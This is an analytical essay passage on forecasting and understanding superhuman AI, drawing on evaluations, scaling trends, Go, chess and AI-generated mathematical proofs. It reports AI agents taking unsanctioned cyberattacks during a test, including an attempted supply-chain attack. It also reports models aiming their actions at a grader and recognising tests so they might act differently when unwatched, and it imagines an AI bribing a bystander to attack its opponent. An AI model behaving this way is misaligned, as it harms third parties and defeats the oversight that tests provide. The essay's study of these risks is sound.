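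The forecaster's 89 percent also depended on knowing what the model believed about the grader, which the experimenters knew only because they had instilled that belief. A model's writing doesn't always reveal such beliefs. On tests designed to bring out this behavior, the o3 copies wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of their transcripts but aimed their final action at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. Forecasters also can't use a grader's wishes to predict a machine once it is doing work that nobody can grade.

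### Unsanctioned attacks during a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was surprised in July 2026 when AI agents it was testing began acting against real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine test of hacking ability, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 unsanctioned actions and names the models as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The worst action was one agent's attempt to plant harmful code in a piece of open-source software. AISI knew of no resulting harm.

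A mistake in the set-up had left the tasks without an apparent solution, which pushed the models toward more extreme methods. AISI had also not told the models to avoid social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access or help. According to Cyber Daily, AISI said it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. Its professional evaluators had tested many models, but they wrongly predicted how these models would behave without the instructions.

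In October, AISI published an investigation of why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, an attack on people through software they rely on. The model may have mistaken the target for part of the test, or it may have known that nobody wanted the attack and gone ahead because it served its task. Pinker doubted that a brilliant machine would make the first kind of blunder.

A forecaster would need to know which case applied, because convincing the model that the target was real might well stop it in the first case but would probably make little difference in the second.

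### Smooth trends and surprising abilities

Developers can predict a model's *loss* in *pretraining* fairly well. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Loss is the score that Binz and colleagues used for Centaur, applied here to text, and a lower loss means better predictions. Loss generally falls smoothly as models grow, roughly in proportion to *N*^(−α), where *N* is the number of parameters and α is a constant that researchers estimate from smaller models. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

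In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls progress on this measure key to understanding advances in AI and publishes OpenAI's own figures. They show that loss can be a poor guide to what a model will be able to do. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models improved greatly. Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability.

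That index comes from the research group Epoch AI, whose *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, in the middle of the period when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that only three of four measures sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, based on programming problems that models get five attempts to solve without outside tools, continued on its old trend.

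The loss itself then began to fall faster than its earlier trend. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, covers 13 OpenAI models that predicted the same sample of OpenAI's code. Their loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Extending the earlier trend for nine months would have given a fall of 0.017, while the new trend gives 0.117.

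According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the break is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its sample was small. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. This seems plausible and would make the break much less mysterious, but gw proposed it after the event, using public information that had not led most people to expect a sevenfold change.

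The capability indices showed no matching break when the loss sped up in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's tentative explanation for this mismatch: models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. The opposite mismatch occurred in 2024, when the index sped up but the loss did not.

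Particular abilities are even harder to predict. When OpenAI published its figures, Yudkowsky commented that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. One reason abilities are hard to predict is that steady progress on the steps of a task can look like a sudden new ability. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90 percent of the time, it completes the whole task 12 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it completes the task 82 percent of the time. To predict the new ability, a forecaster would need to know which steps the task required and how good the model would be at each.

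Sometimes the underlying skill also arrives suddenly. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) examines small networks learning to run algorithms. Their scores stayed flat for a long time and then jumped. During the flat period, the networks had often found part of the solution and were slowly learning which parts of the input to attend to. Looking inside the networks might have given some warning of the jump, which was hard to foresee from the scores alone. These were mostly shallow networks trained on artificial tasks, so the results are weak evidence about the largest models.

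A forecaster can say with some confidence that next year's models will be better, but may not know what they will be better at. This is nearly the reverse of a game against Stockfish, where the rules define winning.

### Which findings might carry over to a superintelligence

Results showing that something can happen carry over to superintelligence better than trends do. The o3 experiment proves that training can produce a capable system with a goal its makers did not intend, and no later discovery about superintelligence can change that. The experiment doesn't show how often this will happen or whether anyone will find a way to prevent it. The trends toward coherent preferences and random mistakes come from models well behind the best of December 2026. The old trend in loss failed when extended nine months beyond its data, and extending these trends to a superintelligence means going much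 further.

Tests may also become less informative as models improve. In a note published by METR in November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor compared 19 tests of alignment with 36 tests of ability, and found that recent models were increasingly able to tell which kind they were taking, often because the situation looked fake. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader and a user as a test, and wrote the code the user wanted. A superintelligence that recognized every test could do very well on them while giving its makers almost no information about how it would behave when it wasn't being tested. This is a problem only if it has some reason to behave differently then, which is what the tests are supposed to find out.

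Randomness looks easier for a smarter machine to remove than bias, the other kind of error that Hägele and colleagues measured. When they averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and the bias stayed the same. In the earlier example, averaging ten of the larger model's answers would cut its variance from 0.05 to 0.005 and leave its squared bias at 0.05, so error-incoherence would fall from 50 to about 9 percent. Hägele and colleagues warn that averaging is often impractical in the real world, where a machine can't undo an action and try again. But a machine could still compare many plans before acting. If it had learned the wrong goal, all the plans would serve that goal, and comparing them would not reveal the mistake.

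## Cases in games and mathematics of people trying to follow a stronger mind

If people were to a superintelligence what Vinge's goldfish is to its owner, they could not understand its world even if it explained everything. Nobody can test this yet, but people already try to follow machines that outperform them in Go, chess and much of mathematics. These machines competently pursue goals that people gave them, so the irrationality objection implies that they should not be very mysterious.

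### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Strong players generally avoided such moves because such moves let the opponent secure territory along the side.

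One of the English-language commentators thought AlphaGo's move was a mistake. The other, the professional Michael Redmond, couldn't tell whether it was good or bad. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost to AlphaGo some months before, said no human would play it, but then came to find it beautiful. Lee thought for more than ten minutes before replying. AlphaGo won that game, and the match 4–1. Lee later said he had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities, until this move convinced him it was creative.

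AlphaGo was not irrational or self-motivated. DeepMind had built it to win, and everybody watching knew that. Move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol still surprised them, though anyone who knew how strong AlphaGo was would have expected it to win. Even the surprise was predictable from AlphaGo's own estimates, since the part of it trained on human games put the chance of a person choosing that move at about one in 10,000.

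Knowing the exact goal did explain some of AlphaGo's other odd moves. It was maximizing its chance of winning, regardless of the margin, so it often gave away points late in a game. If one move wins by 20 points with a probability of 0.90 and another wins by half a point with a probability of 0.95, AlphaGo plays the second. This looked careless to commentators who wrongly assumed that it was maximizing points. These cases support the irrationality objection, but knowing the goal doesn't explain move 37, which puzzled even people who knew it.

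A stronger player can miss something that a weaker one sees. Lee won the fourth game with a move that AlphaGo had rated as unlikely as its own move 37, and AlphaGo's estimate of its chances stayed too high for several moves afterwards.

Go professionals have since learned a lot from programs like AlphaGo. Minkyu Shin and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), used a strong program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals had made over 71 years. Move quality had hardly changed for decades, but it rose after superhuman programs appeared, and players also tried more new moves. Some of this may be memorization, since a player can copy an opening without knowing why it works.

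### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Lisa Schut and colleagues tested more directly whether people can learn a machine's ideas, in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They used AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. For a given position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with a worse one that it had considered. They then looked for a vector *v* such that

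*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at each step, where *z*⁺ is the network's internal activity along the preferred continuation and *z*⁻ is its activity along the worse one. Such a vector picks out something that AlphaZero favors, which may or may not be an idea that people have a name for.

The researchers kept a vector only if it was both teachable and new. It counted as teachable if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn the idea from some example positions and apply it to others. It counted as new if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

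Four top grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving ideas. They were shown how AlphaZero would have played those positions, with no explanation in words, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. All four found AlphaZero's move more often in the last set than in the first, although some improved much more than others.

The study had four participants and no control group, so it can't rule out that they improved because they got used to this kind of puzzle. The researchers also discarded ideas that failed the test for teachability. If AlphaZero has ideas that no weaker mind can grasp, they would have been removed before the grandmasters saw them. The study is decent evidence that people can grasp *some* superhuman ideas, but it can't show that they can grasp all of them.

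Chess also has endgames where showing people the moves has not helped much. When only a few pieces are left, a program can work backward from every possible checkmate and record the best move for every position in a table. These tables now cover all positions with up to seven pieces, and in one such position the winning side needs 549 moves to force mate. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through an earlier example, a win in 262 moves, and thought a grandmaster understood it no better than someone who had learned chess the day before.

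Such a table never makes a mistake, so no player could be more rational. Its purpose is obvious, the result is certain, and anyone can look up the next move. There may be nothing further to understand, only a huge number of cases that happen to work out. If some of a superintelligence's plans were like this, it could not give us an explanation much shorter than the whole calculation.

### Checking a proof, following it and finding it

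A proof is already a kind of explanation, but people can get more or less out of it. Suppose a machine announces that 8051 = 83 × 97. Anyone can *check* this by multiplying. To *follow* it is to see where the two numbers came from:

8051 = 8100 − 49 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7)

Someone who could *find* it would have thought, without help, of looking for a difference of two squares, and could then use the same trick to factor 9991, which is 100² − 3², or 97 × 103.

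In October 2026 OpenAI gave mathematicians 722 manuscripts to check, covering 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model completely solved 63 percent of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27 percent.

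They also report that 42 percent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Checking these results requires no insight, and it rules out slips like the sign error that led OpenAI to withdraw three of the manuscripts the next day. The error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on.

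Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the statement someone typed in. People still have to check that this statement matches what they meant, and Leech and colleagues noted, four days after the release, that nobody had yet done this for the new results. The problem had already come up with OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*, reports that readers worried Lean had verified something weaker than the claim in OpenAI's write-up.

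The computer scientist Henry Yuen gives the best account of having a checked proof without understanding it. In one kind of game he has studied, two players who can't communicate win a round if their answers to a referee's questions fit together. In 2016 he proved that if the players share entangled quantum particles and play *n* rounds at once, their chance of winning every round falls at least as fast as some power of *n*, for example 1/*n*. He left open whether it falls exponentially, for example like 0.9^*n*. For 100 rounds, 1/*n* gives a chance of 1 in 100, while 0.9^*n* gives about 1 in 38,000.

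An OpenAI model proved the exponential version in the summer of 2026. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) guesses that he could check the calculations in an afternoon. But he didn't know why anyone would have tried this approach, what else it could prove, or whether a wider theory made it the obvious choice. The Lean proof gave him no understanding. He spent about an hour asking ChatGPT his questions, and its answers were a jumble of jargon from several fields.

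The machine failed to explain its result to Yuen, one of the few people best prepared to understand it, and the cause seems to have been mostly poor exposition. The proof started where his own paper had stopped, and he suspected that specialists in neighboring fields already knew the techniques. But the manuscript spent pages on routine preliminaries and then introduced the crucial step without comment. People contributed to this too, since OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the company's staff helped prepare the manuscripts, although the model produced the arguments.

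People may also fail to find a proof for reasons that have little to do with ability. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It used existing tools that had not been applied to this problem before. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, that people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture.

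In October another OpenAI result overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which hundreds of papers had assumed. According to the hypothesis, any method for deciding whether a set of simple logical conditions on *n* yes-or-no variables can all hold at once needs, in the worst case, time that grows at least as fast as 2^(*cn*) for some fixed *c* above zero.

Suppose a forecaster in 2025 had known that a rational machine would soon settle this question, and that its only goal was to find the right answer. The forecaster would probably still have predicted the wrong answer, as most experts would have. When a machine's goal is to discover something, knowing that it will succeed tells us little about what it will find.

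### How long it takes to absorb an AI proof

In the accounts so far, mathematicians have understood some proofs faster than others. OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* reports that, by the time the result about points in the plane was announced, outside mathematicians had checked the proof and written a companion paper to explain it. Yuen, however, was still puzzled a few days after he received his proof.

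The local smoothing conjecture shows that checking a proof can be very different from understanding it. A wave can focus very intensely, but Christopher Sogge conjectured in 1991 that it can do so only briefly, so the focusing is much milder at a typical moment than at the worst one. Three mathematicians proved this in two dimensions in 2019. On October 18, 2026, an OpenAI model proved it in every dimension, and a version in the proof-checking language Lean followed the next day. The key was a new auxiliary equation, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026).

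So people knew within a day that the proof was right, but understanding it took separate work. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes asking experts to act as "shepherds", who organize groups to understand the new results. Two of the shepherds for the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, had helped propose the hypothesis. For another result, a group of physicists chose to hold back the model's text and write the paper themselves.

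Many mathematicians had already objected to this order of events. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published in September, presents a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. The signatories accept that AI can solve major problems, but say that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight. Mathematicians would then discuss and simplify it for years, until a student could learn it from a textbook. The signatories fear that companies will mass-produce answers of "true" or "false" faster than anyone can do this work.

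The declaration is about what mathematics is for, and it gives no reason to think that people can't understand AI proofs. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that human mathematics already includes work too long for any individual to fully absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which fills thousands of pages. So it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI produces. Hanson made a similar point in 1998 about subjects too complicated for one person.

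Even a group of mathematicians working together can fall behind. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking on average, or roughly 1,100 hours for all 372. If five specialists needed a month to digest each result, the whole set would take 155 person-years. People might then be able to understand any result they chose but not have time to understand most of them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has no doubt that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the ideas "if and when" they understood them. The alternative, he points out in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), is to leave the understanding to AI as well.

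### Looking inside the machine

AlphaZero could not describe its ideas, so Schut and colleagues had to extract them from its network. Researchers are trying to do something similar with language models. Anthropic's interpretability team, for example, studies what happens inside the company's models. Nobody can yet fully explain how a large model works, but a more modest goal is to translate parts of its internal activity into text.

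People could learn a model's goals from a translation without learning its methods. That would be valuable to a defender of the irrationality objection, who needs to know the goals far more than the methods. But no tool can check a translation the way Lean checks a proof. If a model's goal is translated as helping its user, people can't compare the translation with the original, because they can't read the original. They can test the translation tool on models whose goals they already know, and then hope that it works as well on a stronger one.

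### Solutions nobody would recognize

Vinge claims that people could not understand a superintelligence, which goes further than saying it would surprise them. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds. He calls it *strongly* uncontainable if it also knows facts that people don't and can use them in ways that people would not recognize beforehand as successful.

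His example is someone in the eleventh century who wants a cooler house. Channeling river water through the rooms would make sense to them, but even an exact sketch of an air conditioner would not, because they don't know how pressure affects temperature. A longer entry on the same idea, *strong uncontainability*, makes the test more precise: someone hears the exact strategy and still thinks it unlikely to work until they are told the missing background facts.

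The entry's main argument for expecting this from a superintelligence is that it has happened before, and that there is no clear reason ours should be the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. But people know some subjects well enough to set firm limits. No chemist, however clever, can turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. The historical argument is also partly reassuring, because people in the eleventh century had the same brains as we do, and a good teacher could have given them the knowledge they lacked.

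Move 37 isn't an example of the strong form, which *Advanced agent properties* reserves for cases where people don't know all the rules. Go players know the rules, and the experts who saw the exact move and still doubted it had only failed to calculate far enough. A complete proof isn't an example either, because it gives readers the facts they need to accept it.

The best example is the oscillator from Bird and Layzell's experiment, which turned out to be a radio. An engineer with an exact diagram of the circuit would not have expected it to produce a regular signal without knowing that there were computers nearby whose signals it could pick up. The search program that produced the circuit was not intelligent. Yudkowsky allows for this, since a program can baffle people just by searching possibilities they don't consider. Once the engineers knew about the computers, they understood the circuit.

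A superintelligence might also have abilities that nobody could explain to us even after we had seen them at work, just as nobody could explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee. *strong uncontainability* raises this as an open question. It sets aside the trivial sense in which people could follow the machine's thinking by working through it on paper, which is all that Sullivan's argument from universality guarantees. None of these cases shows such an ability. The chess tables come closest, but the machine there has no understanding that people lack.

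### Where the rules are not fixed

Games and proofs are also the easiest places to follow a stronger mind. Go players agree on what counts as winning, and a computer can check a proof. But if a superintelligence proposed a new tax system, people would disagree about what it was supposed to achieve, the results might take decades to appear, and taxpayers would change their behavior as soon as they heard about it. A grandmaster who doubts one of AlphaZero's moves can go back and try another from the same position, which a country can't do with tax systems.

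*Advanced agent properties* gives human psychology as an example of a rich subject, the kind most likely to have rules that nobody knows yet. Because societies are made of people, a strategy that works through unknown rules is more likely to exist for societies than for Go.

Even tic-tac-toe is simple only as long as the machine sticks to moves on the board. Yudkowsky imagines a player that turns its circuits into a radio, connects to the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent.
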